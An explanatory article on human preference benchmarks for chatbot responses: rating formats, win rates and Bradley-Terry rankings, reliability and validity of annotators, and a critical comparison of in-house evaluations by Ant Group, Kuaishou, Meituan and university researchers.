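# Human preference benchmarks for chatbot responses: rating dimensions and the reliability of annotators

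## What a human preference benchmark measures

A human preference benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts for which people score or compare chatbots' answers. Companies and academic groups use these benchmarks to decide whether a new model is better than an old one or a competitor's, mostly on requests with no single right answer, such as explaining a chart, planning a weekend, or describing what happens in a video. An item consists of a prompt, any image or video that comes with it, and the response or responses to be judged. The people who judge the responses are called annotators, or raters, and they usually work from a rubric, which is a written set of definitions and score levels. They give a preference score, which is an overall verdict on how good or welcome a response is, or separate scores for named qualities, called dimensions, such as fluency and correctness.

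Few language-model benchmarks use human ratings. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 13.0% used human ratings and 1.8% used only human ratings. By contrast, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching, which compares an answer with a stored correct one. Exact matching is inexpensive and anyone can repeat it, but it needs questions with one acceptable answer. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2018) points out that a program writing free text can produce an open-ended range of outputs for a single input, and that it is often unclear which of them people would prefer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes does not exist.

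### One question in three formats

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a snake plant and asks what it is and how to look after it. (The example and its scores are invented.) Answer A reads, in full, "Snake plant. Bright indirect light, water when the soil is dry." Answer B is a friendly, faultlessly written paragraph that misidentifies the plant as an aloe vera, explains where aloes come from, sets out a watering schedule and adds that the gel in the leaves soothes burns. An answer key could include the plant's name, but it could not specify every acceptable wording of the care advice or how much advice this user wanted.

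Annotators might judge the two answers in any of three formats:

| Format | Answer A (correct, terse) | Answer B (fluent, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, 1 to 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Side-by-side choice | loses | wins |
| Dimension scores, 1 to 5 | fluency 4, relevance 5, richness 2, correctness 5 | fluency 5, relevance 5, richness 5, correctness 1 |

For an overall rating, the annotator gives each response one number. Somebody who knows little about houseplants and does not check could easily give A a 4 and B a 6. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) counts it as the format's advantage that it needs no second response. Ratings can also be cheaper to collect than comparisons, but *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that they are poor at putting close items in order. Part of the problem is that the scale has a fixed lowest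 score. Gatt and Krahmer describe an annotator who gives a bad text that score and then cannot go lower for a worse one.

In a side-by-side comparison, the annotator sees two responses and picks one, often with "tie" and "both bad" as further options. Chatbot Arena, a public website, uses this format. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Chiang and colleagues chose the format because they could not get many thousands of users to apply one grading rubric consistently, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

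Comparison also tends to pick up smaller differences than rating does. Gatt and Krahmer report a 2010 experiment by Belz and Kow in which choices were more sensitive than ratings to differences between text-generating systems, and varied less from judge to judge. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found something similar for judgements of how attractive images are. It converted ratings into the choices they implied and compared these with direct choices on the same 612 pairs. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was somewhat higher for the direct choices (0.37) than for the converted ratings (0.31), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

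A choice between two responses shows which one the annotator preferred, but not how good either one is. If both name the wrong plant, one still wins unless the annotator has a "both bad" button and uses it. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI models as judges, argues that comparison also magnifies subtle and often unimportant differences, such as tone. Comparison can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The order of the same responses may depend on whether they are shown one at a time or in pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores from the two formats and found them inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. It suggests that annotators attend to different qualities in each format, which would mean that the format affects what the benchmark measures.

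With dimension scores, the annotator judges each quality separately. Because correctness has its own score, a careful annotator has a reason to look the plant up, and will then give B a 1 for correctness. The plain average of the four scores is 4.0 for both answers, so someone who sees only the average can't tell that B contains an error. An annotator who doesn't look the plant up may well give B a 5 for correctness too, and then the dimension scores don't show the error either.

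Some benchmarks combine formats. In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025), judges compared two chat responses and recorded a win, tie or loss on each of four dimensions, including how specific and how interesting each response was. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared systems that read text aloud in Indian languages, asked raters for an overall choice first. The interface locked that choice, then asked about six separate qualities of the same two recordings. The designers wanted a first impression that the detailed questions had not influenced, and a breakdown that might help explain it.

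### From choices to a ranking

The usual summary of side-by-side choices is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which annotators choose one model's response over another's. A win rate of 50% means that annotators favor neither model overall. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) follows a common rule of counting a tie as half a win for each model. Under this rule, a model with 110 wins, 20 ties and 70 losses in 200 comparisons has a win rate of 60%.

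With many models, a plain average of win rates can mislead, since a model that has met mostly weak opponents looks strong. The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every chatbot one strength score and picks the scores that best fit all the recorded choices at once. If two chatbots have strengths a and b, the probability that annotators prefer the one with strength a is

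P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two chatbots of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning, and the chance depends only on the difference between their strengths. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) notes that the World Chess Federation ranks players with the same model. Public leaderboards often convert the scores to a chess-like scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. On that scale, the 60% win rate above is a lead of about 70 points. *VisionArena* (2024) applied the method to votes on chatbots that read images.

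### Reliability and validity

Suppose three annotators compare the two answers about the plant without looking it up, and all three choose B. They agree perfectly, but they are all wrong if the question is which answer is correct.

Reliability is how consistently the same responses would get the same scores from other raters, or from the same rater on another day. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is named for. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. The mercury one is precise to within 0.1°C and the infrared one to within 0.4°C, so the mercury one is more reliable. If the maker had printed its scale two degrees too high, its readings would still agree closely with each other, but they would all be wrong.

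Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition of validity, because when annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are mistaken or the categories do not suit the material. Good agreement does not guarantee validity, since two observers of an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Researchers nevertheless tend to report only agreement. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to reliability being much easier to measure. A second round of annotation is enough to estimate reliability, whereas validity needs an independent standard, such as a botanist or a plant guide for a question about plants.

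AI judges can also agree with each other and be wrong, because they share many of their errors. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used a panel of models from several companies but did not treat their agreement as proof that they were right. As a check, two independent clinicians and the study's physician author judged 50 of the items.

Bean and colleagues define a benchmark's validity as the degree to which its score is evidence for a claim about the thing it is meant to measure. The validity of the three votes for B therefore depends on the claim they are used to support. They are good evidence that these annotators liked B better, but poor evidence that the model behind B understands images better. It is also unclear whether they show what the annotators would prefer if they knew the plant's name.

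Benchmarks also differ in whose preference they measure. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while hired annotators for a fixed benchmark usually judge answers to someone else's and have to guess what that person wanted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, acknowledge that their annotators could misread a user's intention.

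### A short history

Researchers were rating machine-written text on separate dimensions long before chatbots became consumer products. Gatt and Krahmer list fluency and accuracy as the most common criteria. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) surveyed 20 papers on dialogue systems published since 2018 and found that the ratings were inconsistent. The papers used 21 names for dimensions, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Fluency was the most common, and the nine papers that rated it used scales ranging from 0–2 to 1–10. Many of the names were synonyms, and Finch and Choi reduced most of them to grammaticality, relevance and informativeness. Four of the papers also asked annotators for a preference, sometimes instead of ratings.

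*RESEE* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical late example of this older design. It introduced a dialogue system that drew on images and compared two versions of it with four text-only models of the time, including GPT-2. Three undergraduates each judged 100 responses from each of the six models on four aspects, making 7,200 judgements in all. They scored fluency, informativeness and relevance from 1 to 5, and answered yes or no on whether a response made sense and was specific to its context. The rubric described scores of 1, 3 and 5, and reserved 2 and 4 for when a student hesitated between them. Relevance meant closeness to a reference reply, so a good response that took the conversation in a different direction could score badly. Factual errors had no separate score, but were one of several reasons to answer that a response did not make sense.

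By then the leading laboratories had moved to a single overall preference, largely because they had begun to train on it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early example, in which annotators picked the best of four responses. The decisive example was InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained the chatbot to score well with that model. They also used human preference as their main test and reported, for example, that annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time. They told annotators to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

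The 2019 paper had already warned that it is "perilous" to test a model on the same group of annotators who trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to please them, but not that their judgements capture what the developers care about.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, described a single overall score as the de facto standard for open-ended tasks, but objected that it hides how annotators reached it and why one response beat another. To check this score against separate criteria, they had one group of annotators give overall scores from 1 to 5 and another mark the same responses for ten types of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and false statements. Ouyang and colleagues had already collected eleven yes-or-no labels alongside the overall rating, including one for made-up facts. Developers of chatbots that read images and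 video, including the teams behind the Chinese models Ming-Omni and Keye-VL, have since gone back to rating separate dimensions in their own benchmarks.

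## How companies build and review small in-house benchmarks

Companies that release an AI model usually publish a technical report that describes its training and lists its test scores. Most of the scores come from public benchmarks that anyone can rerun, but some come from private benchmarks that the company built itself. In-house benchmarks that use human raters tend to be small, since somebody has to read every response. A technical report can describe one company's methods closely, but it can't show how common they are. Two reports that Chinese companies published in 2025 give enough detail to follow much of the process from raw prompts to score table. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the methods are now of more interest than the rankings.

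### Ant Group's 1,025 items

Inclusion AI, a research group at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes its human preference benchmark in *Ming-Omni* (2025). The report introduces a model that takes in text, images, sound and video. It also gives test results for a small version called Ming-Lite-Omni.

The group made its test items the same way it had made its training data. It started with conversations from apps, search queries from websites, and instruction datasets, which are collections of requests with suitable answers. When a conversation or query contained only text, the group used a search engine to find a web image to go with it. AI models then wrote questions and answers, and both AI models and skilled annotators assessed the quality of the pairs. For the benchmark, annotators reviewed every item to make sure the set was "clean and reliable".

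Suppose someone asks an app how to get rid of fruit flies. A search engine finds a photo of a vinegar trap, and a model writes a question about it, such as why the jar has a paper funnel in its neck. Only the topic comes from a real user. A reviewer can reject an item whose picture doesn't match its question, but can't tell whether any user would have asked that question. The group still presents the scores as evidence of how the model being tested behaves "when communicating with real users".

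The benchmark has five dimensions, which the group adapted from SuperCLUE-V, an earlier Chinese benchmark for models that read images. The comparison model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A later announcement, Ant Ling's *Introducing Ming-Lite-Omni V1.5*, adds scores for an upgraded model:

| Dimension | Ming-Lite-Omni | Version 1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.479 | 4.5 | 4.308 |
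| Fluency | 4.907 | 4.91 | 4.765 |
| Richness | 3.498 | 3.69 | 3.828 |
| Format | 4.740 | 4.8 | 4.727 |
| Correctness | 3.856 | 3.92 | 3.741 |
| Average | 4.296 | 4.365 | 4.274 |

The original Ming-Lite-Omni leads Qwen by 0.022 on average. It scores 0.013 to 0.171 higher on four dimensions but 0.330 lower on richness. Inclusion AI describes the model's responses as more relevant, more fluent, better formatted and less prone to hallucination (making things up), but doesn't mention richness. A customer who wanted fuller answers would have reason to pick Qwen based on the same scores.

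Qwen's scores are identical to the third decimal place in the two publications, so Ant Ling seems to have reused the old scores instead of having Qwen's responses scored again alongside those of version 1.5. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because some of the 0.069 gain over the original model could come from different raters, or from the same raters becoming more lenient. Ant Ling also renamed the format dimension from "Format Appropriateness" to "Format aesthetics", but Qwen's score for it stayed at 4.727. On other internal test sets, Ant Ling reports an 87% win rate for version 1.5 over its predecessor.

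Neither publication states who scored the responses, how many raters judged each one, what scale they used, or how well they agreed. The appendix to *Ming-Omni* lists only training datasets. The scale probably ran to 5, since no score is higher. A model, rather than people, could have produced the scores, because "human preference" in the benchmark's name could describe what they are supposed to reflect.

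Inclusion AI gives a fuller account of another benchmark in the same report, a set of 29,924 multiple-choice questions about plants, animals, dishes and other things in pictures. One group of annotators verified the image-text pairs and wrote four wrong answers for each question. A second group checked that the wrong answers differed in meaning from the right one but looked similar enough to mislead a weak model. It hardly matters who marks a multiple-choice question once it has a reliable answer key. The choice of rater matters much more for open-ended responses, because two raters may score the same answer differently. Checking that the questions make sense doesn't show whether raters would agree on the scores.

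### Testing on the same kind of data as training

Inclusion AI used the same procedure to produce the 1,025 items and the data for Ming-Omni's preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. It sorted question-answer pairs from 41 subcategories in nine domains into good and bad ones, then used them in the last stage of training for understanding.

Testing a model on held-out data similar to its training data is a normal way to check whether training worked, but it is less suitable for comparing the model with a competitor's. Ming-Lite-Omni was trained on questions from the same sources as the test questions, and on answers that had passed the same kind of quality check. Qwen was trained separately, to match what its own developers and annotators wanted. A higher score for Ming-Lite-Omni could mean that people in general prefer its answers, or that it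 has learned what Ant Group's reviewers like.

The training and test sets may also contain near-duplicates, since two people might type almost the same search query and the procedure could turn one into a training example and the other into a test item. In its account of the benchmark, Inclusion AI doesn't mention checking for this or say whether the annotators who assessed the training data also worked on the test. If they did, the 2019 warning against using the same annotators for a model's training and test data also applies.

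All of this should favor Ming-Lite-Omni, so its average lead of 0.022 is even less impressive. Its deficit in richness is more believable, because the model fell behind on a test that suited it. Inclusion AI could have reduced this advantage by drawing test items from a different app or a later period and hiring annotators who had no part in the training.

### Kuaishou's reasons for a private benchmark

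The Keye Team at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, gives a longer account of its methods in *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025). It had already tested its model, Keye-VL, on dozens of public benchmarks, and lists four reasons for building a private one as well:

- Public test questions may have leaked into a model's training data, which is known as contamination.
- Most public benchmarks are in English and miss Chinese expressions, cultural context and local needs.
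- They concentrate on perception and simple reasoning, and neglect practical work such as understanding short videos.
- Their questions are mostly true-or-false, multiple-choice or fixed-answer, whereas users ask open-ended ones.

Contamination is the only reason to keep such a benchmark private, since a public one could also have Chinese, open-ended questions about short videos. Kuaishou did release KC-MMBench, a benchmark drawn from its own business. It has 1,840 items with fixed answers, and one task is to decide whether two pictures show the same product. Keye-VL averaged 68.03% on it, and the runner-up, MiMo-VL, averaged 57.62%. Kuaishou has not released its open-ended benchmark, which needs human raters.

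Contamination is a problem because a model that has seen a question before can recall the answer instead of working it out. The Keye Team compared its training data with samples from public benchmarks, removed close matches, and found significant leakage in several public datasets. To keep its private benchmark clean, the team checks timestamps, inspects every item by hand, and regularly replaces old items. It also adds tasks that target the model's weaknesses.

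These measures have drawbacks. If the items change between months, the scores come from different tests. Tasks chosen for Keye-VL's weaknesses may be unusually hard for Keye-VL at first, and unusually easy once the team has worked on them. Developers can also try several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on the private test, which fits the model to the benchmark even though no test question enters the training data. Outsiders can't check for either problem when they can't see the items.

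### The Keye-VL evaluation

The Keye Team organized its benchmark as a tree of capabilities. The upper level has broad abilities, such as basic visual skills, complex reasoning and safety, and the lower levels divide these into specific tasks. This structure makes it easy to spot branches without items and lets the team report a score for each branch.

For the human evaluation, the team drew 150 open-ended questions about images and 150 about videos. It put them to Keye-VL and three other models of similar size, which makes 1,200 responses. Keye-VL and MiMo-VL worked through intermediate reasoning before answering, while the other two answered directly, so the comparison is partly between ways of running a model. Three annotators independently scored each response, and the team combined their scores as follows:

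| | Keye-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Video: overall** | 3.33 | 3.31 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| Correctness | 3.34 | 3.41 | 2.87 | 3.07 |
| Comprehensiveness | 4.36 | 3.93 | 3.32 | 3.43 |
| Relevance | 4.83 | 4.85 | 4.59 | 4.43 |
| Fluency | 4.89 | 4.89 | 4.83 | 4.79 |
| Creativity | 3.75 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| **Image: overall** | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.67 | 3.71 |
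| Correctness | 4.05 | 3.82 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Comprehensiveness | 4.49 | 4.43 | 4.40 | 4.49 |
| Relevance | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.93 | 4.74 |
| Fluency | 4.89 | 4.94 | 4.87 | 4.72 |
| Creativity | 3.69 | 4.06 | 3.69 | 3.81 |

The overall score is a weighted and capped combination of the dimension scores, which is why Keye-VL's overall video score of 3.33 can be lower than all five of its dimension scores.

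Keye-VL comes first overall on both halves, and the team concludes that it offers a better user experience than the other three models. On video, though, it leads Qwen by only 0.02, and Qwen scores higher for correctness. A second table in *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* divides the video results by capability, and there Qwen leads in five of eight categories:

| Video capability | Keye-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
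|---|---|---|
| Recognizing visual elements | 3.89 | 3.54 |
| Understanding the order and timing of events | 2.92 | 2.96 |
| Description | 3.08 | 3.58 |
| Creative tasks | 3.17 | 3.50 |
| Questions that need background knowledge | 2.78 | 2.00 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | 3.50 |
| Specialist subjects | 3.36 | 4.40 |
| Robustness | 3.50 | 3.42 |

Qwen did better than Keye-VL on the description and creative tasks, although the team cites Keye-VL's high comprehensiveness and creativity scores as signs of its ability in description and creative narration. The 150 video items average fewer than 19 per category, so a few responses could reverse many of these differences.

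On images, Keye-VL shares the lowest creativity score with InternVL3. The team interprets this as the result of a deliberate focus on other abilities, "not as a deficiency." That may be true, but the team doesn't test this explanation or excuse the other models' low scores in the same way. The company that built the model also chose the questions, organized the scoring and explained the results. To its credit, it published enough detail for readers to dispute the explanation.

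Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears in both companies' tables. Ant Group gives it 3.828 for richness, and Kuaishou gives it 4.43 for comprehensiveness on images, a similar dimension. The difference could come from the questions, the definitions or the raters, and the published information isn't enough to separate these causes.

### What adjudication repairs and hides

When Kuaishou's three annotators disagreed about a response, a professional panel from outside the team made the final decision. This process, called adjudication, can correct mistakes that averaging would only dilute. Suppose an answer calls a snake plant an aloe vera. Two annotators give it a 5 for correctness, and the third looks the plant up and gives it a 1. The average is 3.7, which is too high for a wrong answer. A panel that asks why the third annotator disagreed will find the error and can give the answer a 1.

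Adjudication makes less sense when the annotators differ in taste. If three people give a story 5, 3 and 2 for creativity, perhaps none of them has made a mistake. A panel that settles on 3 adds a fourth opinion and hides the disagreement, because the final table looks the same as if all three annotators had chosen 3.

The Keye Team does not report how often the panel stepped in, how large a disagreement had to be, or whether the panel knew the earlier scores, and it gives no figure for how well the annotators agreed beforehand. The results mostly reflect the annotators' judgment if the panel decided 5% of the scores, but depend heavily on the panel if it decided 40%. In that case, another company using the same rubric with a different panel might get a different ranking. Agreement has to be measured before adjudication, because adjudication leaves every response with a single agreed score.

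The procedure also misses errors that all the annotators share, because the panel sees only disputed responses. Sending it a random sample of the undisputed ones would give some idea of how common such errors are.

### An evaluation by outsiders

Li, Jiang and colleagues, in *Seeing and Understanding*, describe a larger evaluation in which researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Xi'an Jiaotong University tested 17 American and Chinese models on Chinese-language questions about images. The set has more than 170 questions with definite answers and more than 220 open-ended ones, across 22 tasks that range from reading handwriting to explaining internet memes.

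They limited contamination mainly by using new questions. They wrote their own for existing photos, so that a model that had seen a photo in training would still face an unfamiliar task, and took many of the school-subject questions from the 2024 Chinese entrance exams. They also wrote questions that a model could not answer from the text alone. Ant Group's procedure carries more risk of producing questions that can be answered without the image, because it adds images to requests that users originally made without one.

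Twenty raters, all with at least a bachelor's degree and experience with language models, took an online training session and then scored responses from 1 to 7. At least three raters scored each response. Li and colleagues advised them to work for no more than two hours at a stretch, to ignore the length of a response, and not to guess which model had written it. These instructions address known sources of bias, but they depend on the raters' self-control. The raters scored each response separately, but they could compare responses from different models because the screen showed them side by side, below the question and any reference answer. Li and colleagues don't mention whether they shuffled the order of the responses.

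The researchers report a Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, above 0.7. A single figure for the whole evaluation can hide differences between tasks, because raters probably agree more about whether a model has read a sign correctly than about whether an advertising slogan is good. The researchers also publish individual scores for a few responses. One model misread one character on a banner about Beijing's Olympic bid, and raters gave it 3, 3 and 4 for accuracy. The researchers averaged these scores to 3.33 rather than asking a panel to choose between 3 and 4.

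The scoring took 140 hours. With 17 models and three raters each, the open-ended questions alone required more than 11,000 judgements. If the 140 hours are the combined time of all the raters, they spent less than about 45 seconds on each judgement on average. That may be enough to compare an answer with a reference, but not to research an unfamiliar claim. Human evaluation was still slow, and several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not tested because they came out after the scoring had begun.

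OpenAI's GPT-4o came first with an average of 73.7 out of 100, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 72.2. Li and colleagues converted seven-point ratings to percentages by dividing by seven, so the lowest possible score is 14, not 0. Alibaba's Qwen-VL ranked third on perception, reasoning and creative work combined, but fell to fifth when safety was added as a quarter of the total score. All the raters were based in China, and the researchers caution that the raters' judgements of beauty and creativity may not carry over to other cultures.

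### When the item is a conversation

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, tried to measure how well LongCat-Flash-Omni, a model that takes visual and audio input and produces speech, handles live conversation, which fixed questions can't measure. Ten trained people held conversations of about three minutes with LongCat-Flash-Omni and seven competing systems. They recorded 200 conversations per system, divided equally among problem solving, entertainment, self-improvement and emotional support.

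Three users from a pool of 250 then watched each recording and rated it from 0 (completely unnatural) to 3 (completely natural and fluent). ByteDance's Doubao averaged 1.92, GPT-4o 1.79, LongCat-Flash-Omni 1.37 and iFlytek Spark 1.25. Meituan published a 95% confidence interval, a kind of margin of error, for every score. The intervals for LongCat-Flash-Omni (1.30 to 1.44) and Spark (1.18 to 1.32) overlap slightly, so third place is not quite certain. Meituan also reported that its own product, LongCat-Flash-Omni, came third, which gives readers some reason to trust the test.

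Because no two conversations are the same, this design may have given one system easier ones. The testers also used the competing systems' public apps and websites, so anyone who recognized a voice or a screen layout could have known which product it was.

Meituan also had experts judge what made each conversation good or bad. The experts rated accuracy as good in 36.0% of conversations with LongCat-Flash-Omni and 40.0% of those with Qwen3-Omni, another Alibaba model. Users still rated LongCat-Flash-Omni as far more natural, with a score of 1.37 against 0.81. Response timing may explain much of this difference, since it satisfied the experts in 49.5% of conversations with LongCat-Flash-Omni but only 1.5% of those with Qwen3-Omni.

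*Ming-Flash-Omni* (2026), Inclusion AI's report on a successor to Ming-Omni, describes a set of 2,200 question-answer pairs based on 380 videos, including documentaries, TV shows and video games. The company's staff picked the videos and had an AI model write dialogues about them. Ten annotators then revised and double-checked the dialogues to match how people like to converse.

The annotators did not score any of the tested models. GPT-4o did, by comparing each response with the revised answer and rating it from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, which Inclusion AI converted to a 100-point scale:

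| Dimension | Ming-Flash-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni | Ming-Lite-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.23 | 68.03 | 60.91 | 54.03 | 44.63 |
| Completeness | 65.07 | 69.07 | 58.03 | 53.68 | 40.58 |
| Relevance | 90.07 | 86.85 | 83.65 | 78.00 | 69.28 |
| Naturalness | 99.36 | 98.99 | 99.31 | 98.28 | 95.65 |
| Proactivity | 53.85 | 52.02 | 42.51 | 46.25 | 28.78 |
| Average | 75.92 | 74.99 | 68.88 | 66.05 | 55.78 |

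People's preferences enter this benchmark only through the reference answers, so a response that takes the conversation in a different direction from them could lose points even if the ten annotators would have enjoyed it. *Ming-Flash-Omni* claims a lead over Gemini on completeness, but its table shows Gemini ahead by four points. Inclusion AI has promised to release the benchmark, which would let others repeat the scoring and check such claims.

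### What each evaluation discloses

The five evaluations differ in how much an outsider can check. In the table below, blinding means hiding from the scorer which model wrote a response.

| | Ant Group: preference | Kuaishou | Ant Group: video dialogue | Meituan | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,025 | 150 image, 150 video | 2,200 question-answer pairs | 200 conversations per system | More than 390 |
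| Who scored | Not stated | Three annotators per response, with a panel for disputes | GPT-4o | 250 users, three per recording, plus experts | 20 trained raters, at least three per response |
| Blinding | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Raters told not to guess the model |
| Order of responses | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Side by side, order not stated |
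| Agreement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Alpha above 0.7 |
| Margin of error | None | None | None | 95% intervals | None |
| Release of test items | None described | Kept private | Promised | None described | Examples only |

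## How rating dimensions are defined and combined

Ant Group and Kuaishou both publish scores for relevance, fluency and correctness, but the same word can mean different things in different benchmarks. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* defines each of its five dimensions in a sentence or two. *Ming-Omni* only names its dimensions, and definitions from SuperCLUE-V, the benchmark that inspired them, are hard to find.

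Three other benchmarks have written definitions that can be compared with Kuaishou's. *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models* (Oi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) presents MMHE, a collection of human scores for short texts that models wrote about images. *ProBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,000 image-based questions that professionals submitted, based on their daily work. *IntReal* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests models that produce travel guides, recipes and stories combining text and pictures. AI models do most of the judging in ProBench and IntReal, but they work from written criteria much as human annotators do.

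### Relevance and fluency

Researchers define relevance in different ways. Suppose a user photographs a bus timetable and asks when the last bus leaves on Sundays, and the response gives the right time but adds a paragraph on the history of the bus company. For Kuaishou, relevance means that a response "directly addresses the user's query" and stays tied to the image or video, so an annotator could reasonably give this one full marks. The judge in ProBench should mark it down, because Yang and colleagues define relevance as "avoiding extraneous or tangential information". RESEE, the 2023 dialogue study, used relevance to mean closeness to a reference reply.

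Kuaishou's fluency dimension covers "grammatical correctness, coherence, logical flow, and readability". Oi and colleagues split these qualities between fluency ("grammatical accuracy and natural flow") and clarity (how easily a reader can understand the text). Yu and colleagues' text logicality dimension combines coherence with factual accuracy. A grammatical answer that gives the time of the last bus as 22:40 and later as 21:15 could lose points for fluency in one benchmark, clarity in another and logicality in a third.

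### Richness

The names for this dimension include richness, comprehensiveness and completeness, and the definitions differ more than the names do:

| Benchmark | Name | What earns a high score | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Information richness | Not defined | Not stated |
| Kuaishou | Comprehensiveness | In descriptions, main subjects and finer details; in answers, enough explanation or reasoning | Not mentioned |
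| MMHE | Completeness | "All relevant and significant details" of the image and text | Lowers a separate conciseness score |
| ProBench | Completeness | "All essential aspects" of the question | Counts against the response under conciseness |
| IntReal | Text richness | Informative and complete text | Lowers the richness score itself |

Three different answers to the question about the bus could all be correct. The first is just "22:40". The second gives the time, explains that it is the last entry in the Sunday column, and adds that, according to a footnote, the bus doesn't run in January. The third gives the time, lists every other Sunday departure, and describes the company's logo.

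Kuaishou's annotators should prefer the second answer to the first, because their rubric calls for an explanation "rather than merely stating a result". The first answer may already be complete under ProBench's definition, unless the judge considers the footnote essential. An MMHE annotator could give the third answer a high score for completeness and a low one for conciseness. IntReal's judge would have to combine both qualities in a single score, and would probably score the third answer below the second because the third is padded.

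An annotator might also call an answer rich because it is vivid or imaginative. Kuaishou scores these qualities separately, as creativity, and mainly on creative tasks. Ant Group has no creativity dimension, so its raters may have rewarded lively writing under richness. Qwen's lead in richness could therefore come from more facts, fuller explanations, a livelier style or longer answers. These would matter to different customers, and a developer trying to close the gap would need to know which of them explained it.

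IntReal's richness score is the percentage of generated texts that win or tie when a model compares each one with a real text from the web. A score of 28 therefore means that 28% of the generated texts were rated at least as good as the real ones, whereas an average rating converted to a percentage would describe how good the typical text was.

### Format and correctness

Of these five, only Ant Group scores format. The dimension's change of name from appropriateness to aesthetics matters because a response that puts a simple yes-or-no answer into a neat table might score badly on appropriateness but well on aesthetics. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, use a statistical adjustment to remove the effect of features such as length and formatting marks from ProBench's rankings.

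Rubrics also differ in which errors they count under correctness. Kuaishou's annotators check both whether a response interprets the image or video correctly and whether any outside knowledge in it is sound. In MMHE, correctness is how accurately a text "reflects the content of the input image and text". Suppose a caption correctly identifies the Eiffel Tower but says it was finished in 1925. The date is clearly an error under Kuaishou's definition but arguably not under MMHE's, since the photo doesn't show when the tower was built. For questions in languages other than English, ProBench's correctness also includes answering in the right language.

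The border between correctness and completeness can be unclear even in a short caption. In an example from Oi and colleagues, a model described a picture of a mango, an orange and a banana as "a pineapple, an orange and a green fruit" in a wooden bowl. Calling the mango a pineapple is a correctness error. "A green fruit" is vague rather than wrong if it refers to the banana, so it belongs under completeness. An annotator who also counts it as a correctness error would lower both scores for the same phrase.

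None of the short definitions specifies how much a minor error should lower a rating. An answer that correctly identifies the last bus but misnames the bus company might receive a 4 from an annotator who focuses on usefulness and a 2 from one who counts errors. IntReal avoids intermediate scores by making text logicality a yes-or-no judgement, but the judge still has to decide whether one small error is enough for a no.

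### Which dimensions still separate models

A ceiling effect occurs when nearly all responses get the top score on a dimension, so the dimension no longer distinguishes better models from worse ones. Fluency is the usual example. Average fluency scores range from 4.765 to 4.91 in Ant Group's results and from 4.72 to 4.94 in Kuaishou's. If annotators gave whole-number scores up to 5, an average of 4.89 means that at least 89% of the scores were fives.

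MMHE shows the same pattern in individual scores. Oi and colleagues took 100 inputs for each of four tasks: captioning an image, answering a question about it, interpreting a document, and describing one object so a reader could pick it out. Three models responded to each input, and three of five expert annotators scored each response on five dimensions, for a total of 18,000 scores. Most fluency scores were fives, even though the models often misunderstood the images. Correctness and completeness scores varied widely on most tasks, and the spread of clarity and conciseness scores fell in between.

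In Kuaishou's results, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the four models depends on the type of item as well as the dimension:

| Dimension | Video: range of averages | Gap | Image: range of averages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.87–3.41 | 0.54 | 3.82–4.05 | 0.23 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.32–4.36 | 1.04 | 4.40–4.49 | 0.09 |
| Relevance | 4.43–4.85 | 0.42 | 4.74–4.93 | 0.19 |
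| Fluency | 4.79–4.89 | 0.10 | 4.72–4.94 | 0.22 |
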